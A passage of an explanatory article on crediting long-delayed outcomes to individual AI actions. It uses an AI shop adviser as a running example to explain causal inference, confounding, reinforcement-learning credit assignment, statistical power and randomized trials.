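# Attributing long-delayed real-world outcomes to individual AI actions

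## What it means to credit a late outcome to an action

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier actions produced a later result, and how much each contributed. It comes up wherever people learn of success or failure only at the end, such as when a chess player loses after sixty moves, or a patient relapses after a year in which the doctor changed the drugs four times. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face it when they judge whether a system does good in the world, and when they train it, which means adjusting it so that it repeats the actions that helped.

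An action's effect on an outcome is harder to trace when the outcome arrives months or years later and many other causes have acted in between. People who work on the problem disagree about what to do. Some think a late outcome carries too little information to be worth tracing. Others would randomly assign users to different systems and compare the results, predict the late outcome from early measures, or compute credit from recordings of the system's work. Still others would judge each action by what was knowable at the time instead of by its outcome.

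Take an AI adviser that serves small shops. Over a year it gives one shop 200 pieces of advice, on prices, stock, opening hours and whether to borrow. The outcome is whether the shop is still open at the end of the year. Meanwhile the council digs up the road outside, a supplier goes bankrupt and the owner has a knee operation. In December the shop closes. "Was it the adviser's fault?" could then mean any of these:

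- Do shops with this adviser survive more often, on average, than shops without it? This asks about the adviser's policy, the rule by which it chooses all its actions.
- Does one kind of advice, say discounting unsold stock, raise or lower survival on average?
- Would this shop still be open if the adviser had not told its owner, in March, to discount the winter coats?

The questions about the policy and about discounting concern an average effect, which is the mean difference in outcome over many cases. The question about the coats concerns a single-case cause, which is an action without which this particular outcome would not have happened. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An adviser may rescue many shops despite having one bad habit. Even a habit that helps most shops may have caused this one to fail.

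### The outcome nobody sees

In standard statistical notation, Y(a) is the shop's outcome if the adviser recommends the discount, and Y(b) is the same shop's outcome if the adviser recommends holding the price. Each is 1 if the shop stays open and 0 if it closes. The effect of the discount advice on this shop is Y(a) − Y(b). It equals −1 if the advice caused the shop to close, +1 if the advice kept it open, and 0 if the outcome would have been the same either way.

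The two quantities are potential outcomes, and only one of them ever occurs. The owner received the discount advice, so Y(a) is on record and Y(b) is the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If the shop closes after its owner gets the discount advice, its history alone can't show whether the advice caused the closure or the shop would have closed anyway.

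An effect in this sense is always relative to an alternative. The March advice to discount may look bad compared with advice to hold the price and good compared with no advice, so the credit due to it is undefined until someone names the comparison. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines credit in AI training in the same way, as the difference in expected reward between the action taken and a declared reference action. That difference also depends on what the system does afterwards and on who scores the result, and changing either of these or the reference action changes what the number measures.

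Holland describes two ways around the fundamental problem. One is to assume that the thing being acted on stays the same between observations. Someone who flicks a light switch is confident of having seen both outcomes, because the room was effectively the same a second earlier. This assumption works for switches and well-understood laboratory equipment. It works badly for a shop, because by the time the shop tries holding its price in April, the events of March have already affected it.

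The other way is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one. If 1,000 comparable shops get the discount advice and 780 survive, while another 1,000 get the advice to hold and 800 survive, the average effect of discounting on survival is about −2 percentage points. The effect on any single shop remains unobserved, and the average does not reveal it. Discounting may have closed 20 shops in every 1,000 and saved none, or closed 120 and saved 100. People disagree about how much one can infer about a single case from an average. Holland thought statistics should concentrate on the effects of causes ("what does discounting do?") and regarded this as a break with older analyses, which started from the causes of effects ("why did this shop close?"). Most of the methods that people now propose for AI systems estimate the effects of causes, but an owner complaining about a lost shop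 is concerned with the cause of an effect.

### When struggling shops ask for more advice

That example depended on the shops being comparable. Suppose the adviser has no effect at all, but healthy shops survive 95% of the time and ask for advice once a week, while struggling shops survive 60% of the time and ask every day. An analyst who compares heavy users with light users will find that heavy users close far more often, and may conclude that the advice is harmful. This is confounding, in which a common cause, here the shop's poor health, drives both the action and the outcome, so the two are correlated even though neither affects the other.

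The usual remedy is to compare shops that match on cash, rent, age and so on. This works only to the extent that the records cover the differences that matter. Zhang gives a small construction, adapted here to shops, that shows how badly it can fail otherwise. Suppose half the shops have some hidden feature, exactly those shops get advice a, the rest get advice b, and every shop survives. Perhaps a would have kept every shop open, while b would have closed the shops with the hidden feature. Advice a then raises survival by 50 percentage points compared with b. Or perhaps b would have kept every shop open, while a would have closed the shops without the feature, so a lowers survival by 50 points. Both possibilities produce identical records, so more data of the same kind would not reveal even the sign of the effect.

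Confounding is harder to handle over a year of advice, because earlier advice changes the shop's situation, which then influences later advice. Discounting in spring may leave the shop short of cash in summer. The shortage may lead the adviser to suggest a loan, and it also affects whether the shop survives. Medical researchers encountered this pattern long ago. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* (Rop, Maposa and colleagues, 2025) describes HIV care before the treatment policy changed in 2016, when doctors started antiretroviral drugs once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, the count guided later treatment, and both the drugs and the count affected the patient's health. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has a chapter on this pattern, which it calls treatment-confounder feedback.

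Invented numbers show why matching fails here. Suppose that:

- spring advice to discount leaves 60% of shops short of cash by summer, and advice to hold leaves 30%;
- in summer the adviser recommends a loan to 80% of the shops that are short of cash and to 10% of the others;
- shops short of cash survive 50% of the time without a loan and 60% with one, while the others survive 90% of the time either way.

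Loan advice helps the shops that need it and harms none. But if the analyst ignores cash, the advice seems to lower survival by 20 points: among shops that held their prices, about 67% of those told to borrow survive, compared with about 87% of the rest. Comparing shops with equal cash in summer corrects this error but distorts the estimate for discounting in spring. Discounting affects survival only through cash, so among shops with equal summer cash, those that discounted and those that held their prices survive equally often, and discounting appears harmless.

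Comparing only cash-poor shops can also make discounting look beneficial. A shop that held its prices and still ran short of cash probably has some other trouble, such as a poor location, so among cash-poor shops, those that held their prices tend to be weaker for reasons outside the data. *Mortality Among Patients Undergoing Blood Transfusion in Relation to Donor Sex* describes both errors in a real case. Red-cell units from female donors tend to contain less hemoglobin, so patients who receive them may need more transfusions. The number of transfusions is linked both to the next donor's sex and to death. Ordinary regression that adjusts for this number hides part of the effect of earlier transfusions and creates a false association through the patients' unmeasured frailty.

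The epidemiologist James Robins developed methods that avoid the dilemma, among them the g-formula, which the software package *gfoRmula* implements. The g-formula works forward in time. For each spring advice, it averages the survival rates at each cash level under the summer advice of interest, weighting each rate by the share of shops that the spring advice puts at that level. With no loans, discounting gives 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66% survival, and holding gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 90% = 78%, which recovers the 12-point difference that matching erased. The method still needs a record of everything that influenced the advice at each step, which is hard to obtain when the adviser reads an owner's free-form messages.

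### Two shops on one street

This notation assumes that a shop's outcome depends only on the advice that shop receives. Rop and colleagues call this non-interference and list it among the conditions an analyst must accept before interpreting any estimate as causal. Interference means that one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, and shops are an obvious example.

Suppose two grocers compete on each of a hundred streets, and the adviser tells one grocer on each street to cut prices. Customers switch to the cheaper shop, and 90% of the advised grocers survive, compared with 70% of their rivals. The apparent effect of the advice is +20 percentage points. But if the advice only moved customers from one shop to the other, giving it to both grocers would leave each with an 80% chance of survival, the same as with no adviser. Choosing the advised grocer by coin toss makes the comparison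 fair, but the comparison still doesn't measure what the adviser would do for the whole town. Each grocer now has four potential outcomes instead of two, one for each combination of whether it is advised and whether its rival is. A grocer with ten rivals would have 2,048.

### The credit assignment problem in machine learning

AI researchers met the same difficulty when building machines that learn from wins and losses, and Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of credit assignment from his observation that each ultimate success is associated with "a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky considered a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could receive a millionth of the credit. He concluded that this works only where the decisions are sufficiently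 independent, and that machines built that way are weak problem-solvers.

Modern reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has a blunter way of using a final result. It does not divide the result at all. The basic rule, the policy gradient, changes the adviser's adjustable numbers after each case by

step size × (result − baseline) × gradient of log-probability of the action taken

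and adds this up over every action in the case. The baseline is the result one would have expected anyway. The gradient is the direction in which to move the adjustable numbers to make that action more likely in that situation.

Suppose a shop has unsold coats in March, and the adviser recommends a discount with probability 0.3 and holding the price with probability 0.7. A single number θ sets the discount probability through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so the gradient of the log-probability for the discount is 1 − p = 0.7. The baseline is 0.8 because 80% of such shops survive. The shop was advised to discount and closed, so the result minus the baseline is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and multiplying this by the gradient gives −0.8 × 0.7 = −0.56. With a step size of 0.1, θ falls by 0.056 and the probability of recommending a discount drops from 0.300 to about 0.288. Had the shop survived, the product would have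 been 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the probability would have risen to about 0.303.

This step doesn't establish that the discount caused the shop to close. The same −0.8 multiplies the gradients of the other 199 pieces of advice, including the sensible ones. Zhang notes that common training methods for language models do this, giving every token (a word or part of a word) the same credit. In a task with dozens of turns, a wrong move at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each correct move after it.

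The rule works anyway because the errors cancel. Averaged over many shops, the change in θ from the March choice is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (survival rate after discount advice − survival rate after hold advice)

The baseline doesn't affect the average push; it only makes the individual steps vary less. If discounting lowers survival by 2 percentage points, the average push is 0.21 × (−0.02) = −0.0042, which is in the right direction. The push from the one closed shop was −0.56, more than a hundred times as large, and nearly all of it was noise. The learner therefore doesn't have to determine whether the action caused the outcome in any single case, as long as it has enough cases for the noise to average out. The pessimists' argument starts from how many cases that would take for real outcomes.

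The cancellation also depends on the adviser drawing its advice at random, with probabilities set only by the information in front of it. The shop's hidden troubles therefore cannot influence the draw except through that information. Each piece of advice is in effect a small randomized experiment, which avoids the confounding that biased the comparison of cash-poor shops. An analyst whose logs lack part of what the adviser saw loses this protection. If the adviser always gave the same advice in the same situation, there would be no comparison to learn from. The rule estimates credit under the present policy, so the value of the March discount includes the effects of any loans the adviser suggests in summer, and it changes when training changes those suggestions.

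### Late results and shared results

Delay is a smaller problem than dividing responsibility among many causes. Suppose the adviser fills in an application for a pavement licence, and the council takes nine months to refuse it because of a mistake on the form. The refusal comes late, but everyone knows which action led to it. The shop's closure also comes late, and somebody has to divide responsibility for it among 200 pieces of advice, the roadworks, the supplier and the knee.

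Theorists have studied the two difficulties separately in a simplified setting known as the bandit problem. A learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions, each of which gives a random reward, and tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) studied rewards that arrive late but are labelled with the choice that produced them. If the rewards follow stable probabilities, delay only adds a fixed amount to the regret bound, roughly the number of actions times the average delay, so it matters very little in the long run. Without stable probabilities, delay multiplies the bound instead. For a typical bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a constant delay of 99 rounds makes it ten times as large. A year in retail probably lies somewhere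 between these cases, because the market changes between the advice in March and its outcome in December.

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) removed the labels in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*. Their learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round, with no sign of which past actions produced them. They call dividing up these sums "hopeless" for a learner that only observes and knows nothing more about how the sums arose. But a learner that chooses its own actions can repeat one long enough that most of the reward arriving in that period comes from it, then move on to the next, and drop actions that do clearly worse. In some versions it also discards the observations from a buffer period between phases. If the learner knows the average delay, the regret bound is nearly the same as with labels. In simulations over 250,000 rounds, with two actions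 that produced a reward 50% and 60% of the time, the learner's regret settled at a constant multiple of that of a learner with labels.

This result is encouraging for kinds of advice and whole policies, which a developer can switch on and off in blocks. It applies only weakly to a single shop's closure, because in the model each choice produces a separate reward and the rewards add up, whereas a shop closes once and the discount may have mattered only because a loan followed it.

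Pignatelli and colleagues also distinguish actions whose effects come late from actions that have hardly any effect, and complain that the literature often confuses the two. Where chance dominates, even an immediate result is weak evidence about the action. They also warn that most credit assignment methods rely on recency, giving more credit to actions closer to the outcome. The last advice a failing shop gets before it closes is probably to hold a clearance sale, and a recency rule would put most of the blame on that advice.

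## The view that late outcomes carry too little signal

Skeptics accept that a late outcome contains some information about earlier actions, but they argue that it contains very little. So much else affects whether a shop survives that an AI adviser's overall effect is small, and the effect of any one piece of advice is far smaller. To detect that effect, a developer might need data from more shops than the adviser will ever serve.

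The best evidence for this view comes from advertising, where large firms have tried hard to measure how a small nudge affects a noisy outcome.

### What 25 advertising experiments could detect

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online ads. The conditions for measurement were unusually good because people were randomly assigned to see the ads or not, the median campaign reached more than a million people, and the firms could link each person to their purchases.

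From the median figures of the 19 retail experiments, Lewis and Rao put together a representative campaign. It cost 14 cents per person. Over two weeks the average person spent $7 with the retailer, with a standard deviation of $75, because purchases were rare but large. The retailer kept half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a healthy 25% on its ad spending, it needed 17.5 cents of extra gross profit per person, or 35 cents of extra sales. The share of the variation in sales that such a campaign explains is

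R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² ≈ 0.0000054

or about five millionths. Whether an experiment can detect the effect depends on the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. With N people in each group, the expected value is

t = √(N/2) × (0.35 / 75)

With two million people split evenly, the expected t-statistic is 3.30, which is usually enough to show that the ads had an effect. With 200,000 people, it falls to 1.04, and the experiment would fail to detect the effect of this profitable campaign 74% of the time.

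The easiest test is whether the ads had any effect. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median experiment at a financial firm 1,241 times larger. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a firm with an estimated return of 20% could not rule out a loss of 30% or a gain of 70%.

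Measuring an ad's effect for longer can weaken the test, because each extra week adds a full week of noise but only whatever effect the ad still has. Lewis and Rao show that this happens when the extra week's effect is less than about half the average of the weeks before it. If an ad raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, including the third week helps only if its effect is at least about 1.75%. So if the effect of advice fades, a result measured after a year may be weaker evidence than one measured after a month. This doesn't apply to advice whose effect builds up, such as advice to borrow to refit the shop.

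Lewis and Rao warn that their findings may not apply to small firms or new products. A campaign that pays for itself raises a small firm's sales by a larger percentage, so its effect is easier to detect. Shop closures are also much more common than the new accounts the financial firms counted, which only about one person in a thousand opened. We therefore can't assume that the advertising figures apply to the shops.

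### How mild targeting swamps the effect

Experiments this weak make it tempting to give up on randomizing and analyze the enormous records that firms already hold. Lewis and Rao argue that this is worse. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30. The ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Now suppose the advertiser aims it at people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy. A comparison of those who saw the ad with those who didn't will show a gap of 0.10 from targeting and 1/6,000 from the ad, so the selection effect is 600 times the true effect. (They write "10% higher", but the arithmetic requires percentage points. If the chance of buying rose by a tenth from a base of 5%, the selection effect would still be 30 times the true one.)

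A larger dataset doesn't fix this, because it reduces only random error. Adjusting for age, income and past purchases would have to remove nearly all of the gap. Nobody can check a statistical model closely enough to rule out an omitted variable that explains as little as two millionths of the variation in sales, which Lewis and Rao calculate would severely bias the estimate.

Firms do make this mistake. Lewis and Rao cite the president of comScore, a data provider, who reported a 300% improvement after comparing people who had seen an ad with people who hadn't. They also describe a very large experiment in which eBay's researchers varied spending on search ads by region. For searches that didn't name eBay, the estimated return was −68%, while ordinary regression on eBay's data grossly overstated the ads' effect.

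An adviser's records have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the gap between healthy and struggling shops was 35 percentage points. That gap could hide the effect of the whole year's advice, which may be a few points.

### How many shops it would take

Suppose that all 200 pieces of advice help equally, that their effects add up, and that together they raise survival by 0.1 standard deviations. If 80% of shops survive without the adviser, the standard deviation of the outcome is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The year's advice then raises survival by 4 percentage points, from 80% to 84%, which would make the adviser a very good product. Each piece of advice contributes 0.0005 standard deviations, or 0.02 percentage points, which means it saves one shop in 5,000.

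Suppose also that the developer wants a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. That means a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, give the standard formula for the number of cases in each of two equal groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcome, d is the effect to detect, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The squared bracket is 7.84.

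When one group of shops gets all the advice and the other gets none, the effect is d = 0.1s, so each group needs 7.84 × 2 / 0.01 = 1,568 shops, or about 3,100 in total.

To measure the average effect of one piece of advice, the March advice about the coats, the developer gives it to half the shops and changes nothing else. The effect is now d = 0.0005s, so each group needs 7.84 × 2 / 0.0005² ≈ 62.7 million shops, or about 125 million in total. An effect 200 times smaller requires 200² = 40,000 times as many shops.

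To estimate the average effect of one piece of advice, the developer flips a coin for each shop and each of the 200 pieces to decide whether the shop gets that piece. The number of pieces a shop receives then averages 100, with a variance of 200 × ½ × ½ = 50. The developer plots survival against that number and fits a line, whose slope is the average effect of one piece. With n shops, the standard error of the slope is s / √(50n). The effect must be 2.8 standard errors, so 0.0005s = 2.8s / √(50n), which gives n = 7.84 / (50 × 0.0005²), or about 627,000 shops.

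The coin flips require so many shops because they give nearly all of them a similar number of pieces, between 86 and 114. That is a narrow range for fitting a line, whereas comparing all with none uses the full range from 0 to 200. If the effects add up, the developer can find the average effect per piece with fewer shops by running the 3,100-shop comparison and dividing the result by 200.

The same formula applies to a single kind of advice. If 20 of the 200 pieces of advice are about discounting, the developer can switch all 20 on or off for each shop and look for an effect of 0.01 standard deviations.

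| What the developer wants to know | What differs between shops | Shops needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the whole year's advice | All 200 pieces or none | about 3,100 |
| Effect of one kind of advice | All 20 pieces of that kind or none | about 314,000 |
| Average effect of one piece | Each piece by coin flip | about 627,000 |
| Effect of one particular piece | That piece or not | about 125 million |

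These figures depend heavily on the assumption of equal effects. The effects of real advice are surely unequal, since whether to borrow matters more than when to close on Tuesdays. If discounting the coats changes survival by 2 percentage points, as in an earlier example, then d = 0.05s and about 12,500 shops are enough, provided that they all have unsold coats in March. The skeptics' case is therefore strong for routine advice but much weaker for the few decisions that can put a shop out of business.

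### One result for 200 actions

The same shortage affects training. Each shop produces one result a year, open or closed. With odds of 80 to 20, that result carries at most 0.72 bits of information, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Divided among 200 actions, that is less than 0.004 bits each.

The policy gradient multiplies every action's gradient by the same final result. If the adviser makes a choice with even odds, and that choice changes a shop's chance of survival by 0.02 percentage points, the average push in the right direction is 0.25 × 0.0002 = 0.00005. The random part of each push is typically about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 4,000 times as large. Averaging over more shops shrinks the random part only with the square root of their number, so it takes 4,000² = 16 million shops to bring it down to the size of the useful part.

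Could a cleverer learning method do better? Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that tries out policies and sees a single number at the end of each run. They assume that the expected result is a sum of hidden contributions, one for each step. Their method looks for step-by-step contributions that add up to the totals it has seen, and at the same time estimates how good each situation is. It then tries the policy that looks best under an optimistic reading of the data, adds the new results and repeats. They prove that the number of runs it needs is at most on the order of

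C × H³ / ε²

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the functions the learner has to fit. H is the number of steps, and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one. C, the coverability, measures how hard it is for one body of data to cover every situation that some policy might reach. A comparable method that sees a reward after every step needs fewer runs by a factor of about H. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight, and 200 steps make H³ equal to 8 million. The bound says how many runs are enough, so a particular problem may need far fewer.

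Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a lower limit on the number of runs needed by learners that work from a fixed set of recordings. When each step is worth between 0 and 1, so that a run is worth up to H, about H⁴/ε² runs are enough if the recordings cover the good actions well, and in the worst case no method can manage with fewer. That is again a factor of H more than with step-by-step rewards. Their worst case has only two actions, each leading to a known next situation, so the extra runs are needed entirely because H rewards are combined into one number.

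Rescaling the total to lie between 0 and 1 turns H⁴ into H², so the requirement grows with the square of the number of actions. The shop figures grow at the same rate (125 million is 4 × 7.84 × 200² / 0.1²), so the rapid growth is not specific to significance tests.

All this assumes that contributions add up, and the results can be much worse when they don't. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, and show that a learner may need on the order of 2^H recorded runs, where H is the number of steps. If each step has two options and only one sequence works, runs chosen by coin flips will almost all fail, and the failures don't show which steps were wrong. For 200 steps, 2^H is about 10^60. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a family of problems with a difficulty number C, in which a learner that checks at most C/40 attempts has, on average, no more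 than a one-in-four chance of seeing even one success. Chen and colleagues construct problems with only two steps in which learning from the total reward takes a number of runs that grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the reward function. With a reward for each step, about d²/ε² runs are enough.

The shop is far from these extremes, because 80% of shops survive even without the advice and the developer sees plenty of successes and failures. But one ruinous loan can undo 199 sensible suggestions, so survival isn't a simple sum of each suggestion's effect. Ren and Xie show that learning stays feasible if the final result preserves enough of the differences between steps, and they define two coefficients to measure this. A developer would have to find out whether shop survival meets that condition.

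### Strategies that nobody can judge in advance

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a related argument from unpredictability in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They argue that others can test an engineer's design on its merits, but that a long-term strategy from the head of a company or country "cannot be assessed with confidence until it is implemented". Even hindsight may not show whether the strategy was good, and they give the business leader Jack Welch as an example.

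Barak and Edelman argue that if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance that a run produces a useful training signal shrinks exponentially with its length. With a 5% risk at each step, about one run in 28,000 gets through 200 steps. A company also can't go back to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives.

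They conclude more broadly that extra intelligence matters less as the horizon grows. Elaborate models beat simple ones at forecasting the weather a few days ahead, but the advantage disappears further out. They think strategy works the same way, so an AI would be a much better engineer than chief executive. As evidence they cite test scores from the Swedish army, on which heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors averaged 7.4. AI Impacts, a research group, pairs this argument with the example of a pinball, whose path soon becomes unpredictable to any player, human or artificial.

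There are good objections to that broader conclusion. Weather forecasts fail at long range because the atmosphere's later state no longer depends predictably on its starting conditions. Money and know-how, by contrast, can accumulate, so an early advantage may last for decades. Barak and Edelman could answer that simple rules capture most of what is predictable over such periods, but that would have to be shown for each field and doesn't follow from chaos alone. The army scores are weak evidence too. Companies choose their leaders for experience, contacts and stamina as well as reasoning, which lowers the leaders' average on any one test. The scores also don't measure abilities far above the human range. Finally, a good pinball player doesn't have to predict the ball's path. AI Impacts notes that a player can do better by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts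 of the board. Similarly, an adviser can tell shops to hold three months' rent in cash, which helps whichever disaster comes.

An unpredictable case can still have a measurable average, which matters more for judging an adviser. A casino can't predict the next roulette spin, but it knows its margin over a million spins very precisely. Barak and Edelman's claim is strongest for one-time events, such as a national industrial policy or a merger of two giant firms. A developer with thousands of similar shops can try the strategy in some of them and see what happens.

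### What large developers can still learn

The natural response to a weak signal is to run a larger trial. A medium-sized software company that is willing to wait a year could run a trial with 3,100 shops, and a very large one could run a trial with 627,000. Lewis and Rao expected experiments to favor massive firms for this reason. Developers can also reduce the noise by adjusting for what they knew about each shop beforehand. If last year's accounts explain half the variation in survival, adjusting for them has the same effect as doubling the sample, so about 1,570 shops would be enough instead of 3,100. No such adjustment would make a trial feasible if it needed 125 million shops.

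Many decisions also don't need a significance test. Feit and Berman point out that a firm choosing between two versions has to pick one anyway, and that picking the wrong one costs little when the two are nearly equal. They calculate the test size that maximizes total profit, counting the customers who receive the worse version during the test. Using sales data from five of Lewis and Rao's experiments and a population of one million, that size is 11,391 people in each group, while a conventional test would need 4,782,433. With the smaller test, the firm would choose wrongly only 6.9% of the time.

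That error rate depends on a generous assumption. Lewis and Rao hadn't reported the effects of these ads, so Feit and Berman assumed that advertising changes sales by about as much as sales differed between the control groups of different campaigns, which is several dollars per person. If the true effect is 35 cents, their formula gives an error rate of about 40%. Still, with 150 shops in each group, a tenth of what the conventional test requires, a developer who keeps whichever version did better will choose correctly about 81% of the time.

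Training can improve the adviser even when the developer can't confidently tell which pieces of advice helped, because it makes many small choices at once. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each of a million shops receives each of the 200 pieces of advice, and the developer then keeps every piece whose estimated effect is positive. The expected t-statistic for each piece is only 0.25, so a significance test would nearly always find nothing. But each estimate has the right sign about 60% of the time, so the developer keeps about 120 of the 200 helpful pieces, compared with 100 by guessing. Survival rises from 82% to about 82.4%.

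A real adviser can do better than that because its advice about coats and its advice about garden chairs come from the same adjustable numbers, so a result in one shop changes what it recommends in many others. If the 200 pieces amount to ten habits of 20 pieces each, and chance switches each habit on or off for a whole shop, then a million shops give an expected t-statistic of 5 for each habit. That is strong evidence about discounting in general but weak evidence about the coats in March.

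As with the policy gradient, weak signals add up like this only if the advice is assigned to shops at random, so that the errors cancel.

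## The view that randomized deployment can supply the credit

The skeptics base their sample sizes on the assumption that chance decides which shops get the advice. People who favor randomized deployment would also use chance to decide which users get which AI system, or which action the system takes, and then compare the outcomes. They accept that the comparison may need a great many cases because randomization frees it of confounding.

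### Why delay doesn't spoil a coin toss

Suppose a developer tosses a coin for each shop in January and gives the adviser to every shop that gets heads. Each shop again has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the adviser and Y(0) without it. The shop's cash, its location and its owner's health affect both outcomes but not the coin toss. The heads shops are therefore a random sample of all the shops, so their survival rate estimates the average of Y(1). The survival rate of the tails shops likewise estimates the average of Y(0), and the gap between the two rates estimates the adviser's average effect.

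This argument doesn't depend on how much time passes or on what else happens. The roadworks would have happened anyway and, apart from chance, they affect heads and tails shops equally often, so they add noise without favoring either group. A loan that the adviser suggests in June is a consequence of the coin toss, so its effect on survival is part of the adviser's effect. The developer doesn't have to record either event, but does have to find out whether each shop survived. If owners who fail with the adviser stop answering emails more often than owners who fail without it, the bias returns.

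Medicine has an example with a delay much longer than a year. *Legacy effect of statins* (Kashef and Giugliano, 2016) reviews a trial that randomly assigned 6,595 middle-aged men in the west of Scotland to pravastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, or a placebo. The men took the pills for five years. After the trial ended in 1995, researchers followed them through death registers and hospital records until 2011. By then, 38% of the placebo group and 34.7% of the drug group had died. The death rate over the whole period was 13% lower in the drug group, with a 95% interval from 6% to 20%.

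Kashef and Giugliano point out that nobody knows which men took statins in the last ten years, and that smoking, other drugs or new diseases may have become more common in one group than in the other. These gaps matter less than they may seem to. The interval already allows for the possibility that more men in one group took up smoking by chance, and if taking pravastatin changed the men's later habits, that change is one of the results of the assignment. But without records of later statin use, nobody can separate the lasting effect of the early pills from the effect of later treatment.

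Random assignment balances the groups only on average. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* quotes the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who says that bad luck can still confound a trial, but that larger groups make severe confounding as improbable as one likes. Suppose a fifth of all shops have some hidden trouble. The share of troubled shops will typically differ between the groups by about 10 percentage points with 30 shops in each group, and by about 1.4 points with 1,568 in each. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* cites Deaton and Cartwright's caution that an unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. The skeptics' objection therefore stands, but only as an objection about the size of the groups.

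### Assigning shops, and assigning whole towns

The simplest design randomly assigns each user to a whole system. Some shops get the adviser, and a holdout group keeps the old version or gets nothing. Comparing the groups gives an estimate of the effect of the adviser's policy. The same design can also estimate the effect of one kind of advice, such as recommending discounts, if the two groups get versions of the adviser that differ only in whether they ever give it.

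The developer has to compare all the shops in their randomly assigned groups, including those whose owners never opened the app. If it dropped those shops, it would be comparing motivated owners in one group with a mixture of owners in the other. If 70% of the shops assigned the adviser use it and the offer alone has no effect, dividing the difference between the two groups' average outcomes by 0.7 gives the average effect on the shops that use it.

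Randomizing individual shops gives misleading results when the shops compete, as the two grocers on one street did. Randomizing whole streets or towns instead keeps rivals in the same group. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) refined this method in a study of job-search help for young, educated people in France. For each of 235 local labor markets, the researchers randomly chose what share of job seekers to help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which individuals to help. Comparing unhelped people in the partly treated markets with people in the untreated markets shows whether helping some job seekers took jobs from others.

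After eight months, job seekers randomly selected for the program were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains didn't last and seemed to come partly at the expense of other job seekers, so the program had very little net benefit. If they had randomized only individuals, they would probably have called it a success.

An experiment in Kenya is closer to the shop adviser and had better results. *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie and Puerto, 2021) studied 3,537 women who ran small businesses, such as vegetable stalls and hairdressers, in 157 markets. In 64 of the markets nobody got training. In the other 93, 1,172 women were randomly selected for a free five-day course, and the rest of the women there were used to measure the effect on competitors. McKenzie and Puerto's research note of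 the same title reports that after three years the trained women's profits were 15% higher than those in the untreated markets, and their businesses were 3 percentage points more likely to have survived.

The experiment found no detectable loss to the competitors. The treated markets had 17% more customers a week, apparently because the trained women kept more reliable hours and sold a wider range of goods. The effects were larger after three years than after one, so waiting for the late outcome strengthened the evidence. McKenzie and Puerto think the effects grew because few of the women borrowed, so they had to build up their stock slowly from profits.

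Assigning the adviser by town shows what happens if everybody has it, which is the policy question that matters to a government or a very large developer. But shops in one town share the same roadworks and factory closures, so 20 shops in one town carry less information than 20 shops in 20 towns, and the estimate is less precise. The method also works badly for shops that sell online, because their rivals may be anywhere.

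### Randomizing one decision at a time

To learn about particular kinds of advice, a developer can randomize the system's advice to each user over time. Researchers in mobile health already do this in micro-randomized trials. In *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes*, Qian, Yoo and colleagues (2020) describe such trials as randomizing each participant repeatedly, often hundreds or thousands of times, with probabilities that the designers set in advance. In one trial, BariFit, a phone system had a 50% chance each morning for 112 days of reminding people who had had weight-loss surgery to log their food.

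Most of these trials measure what happens soon after each prompt, such as whether the person fills in the food log that day. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the method to an outcome that arrives only at the end. The distal causal excursion effect of an action at decision point t is

τ(t) = E[Y(policy with the action at t forced on) − Y(policy with the action at t forced off)]

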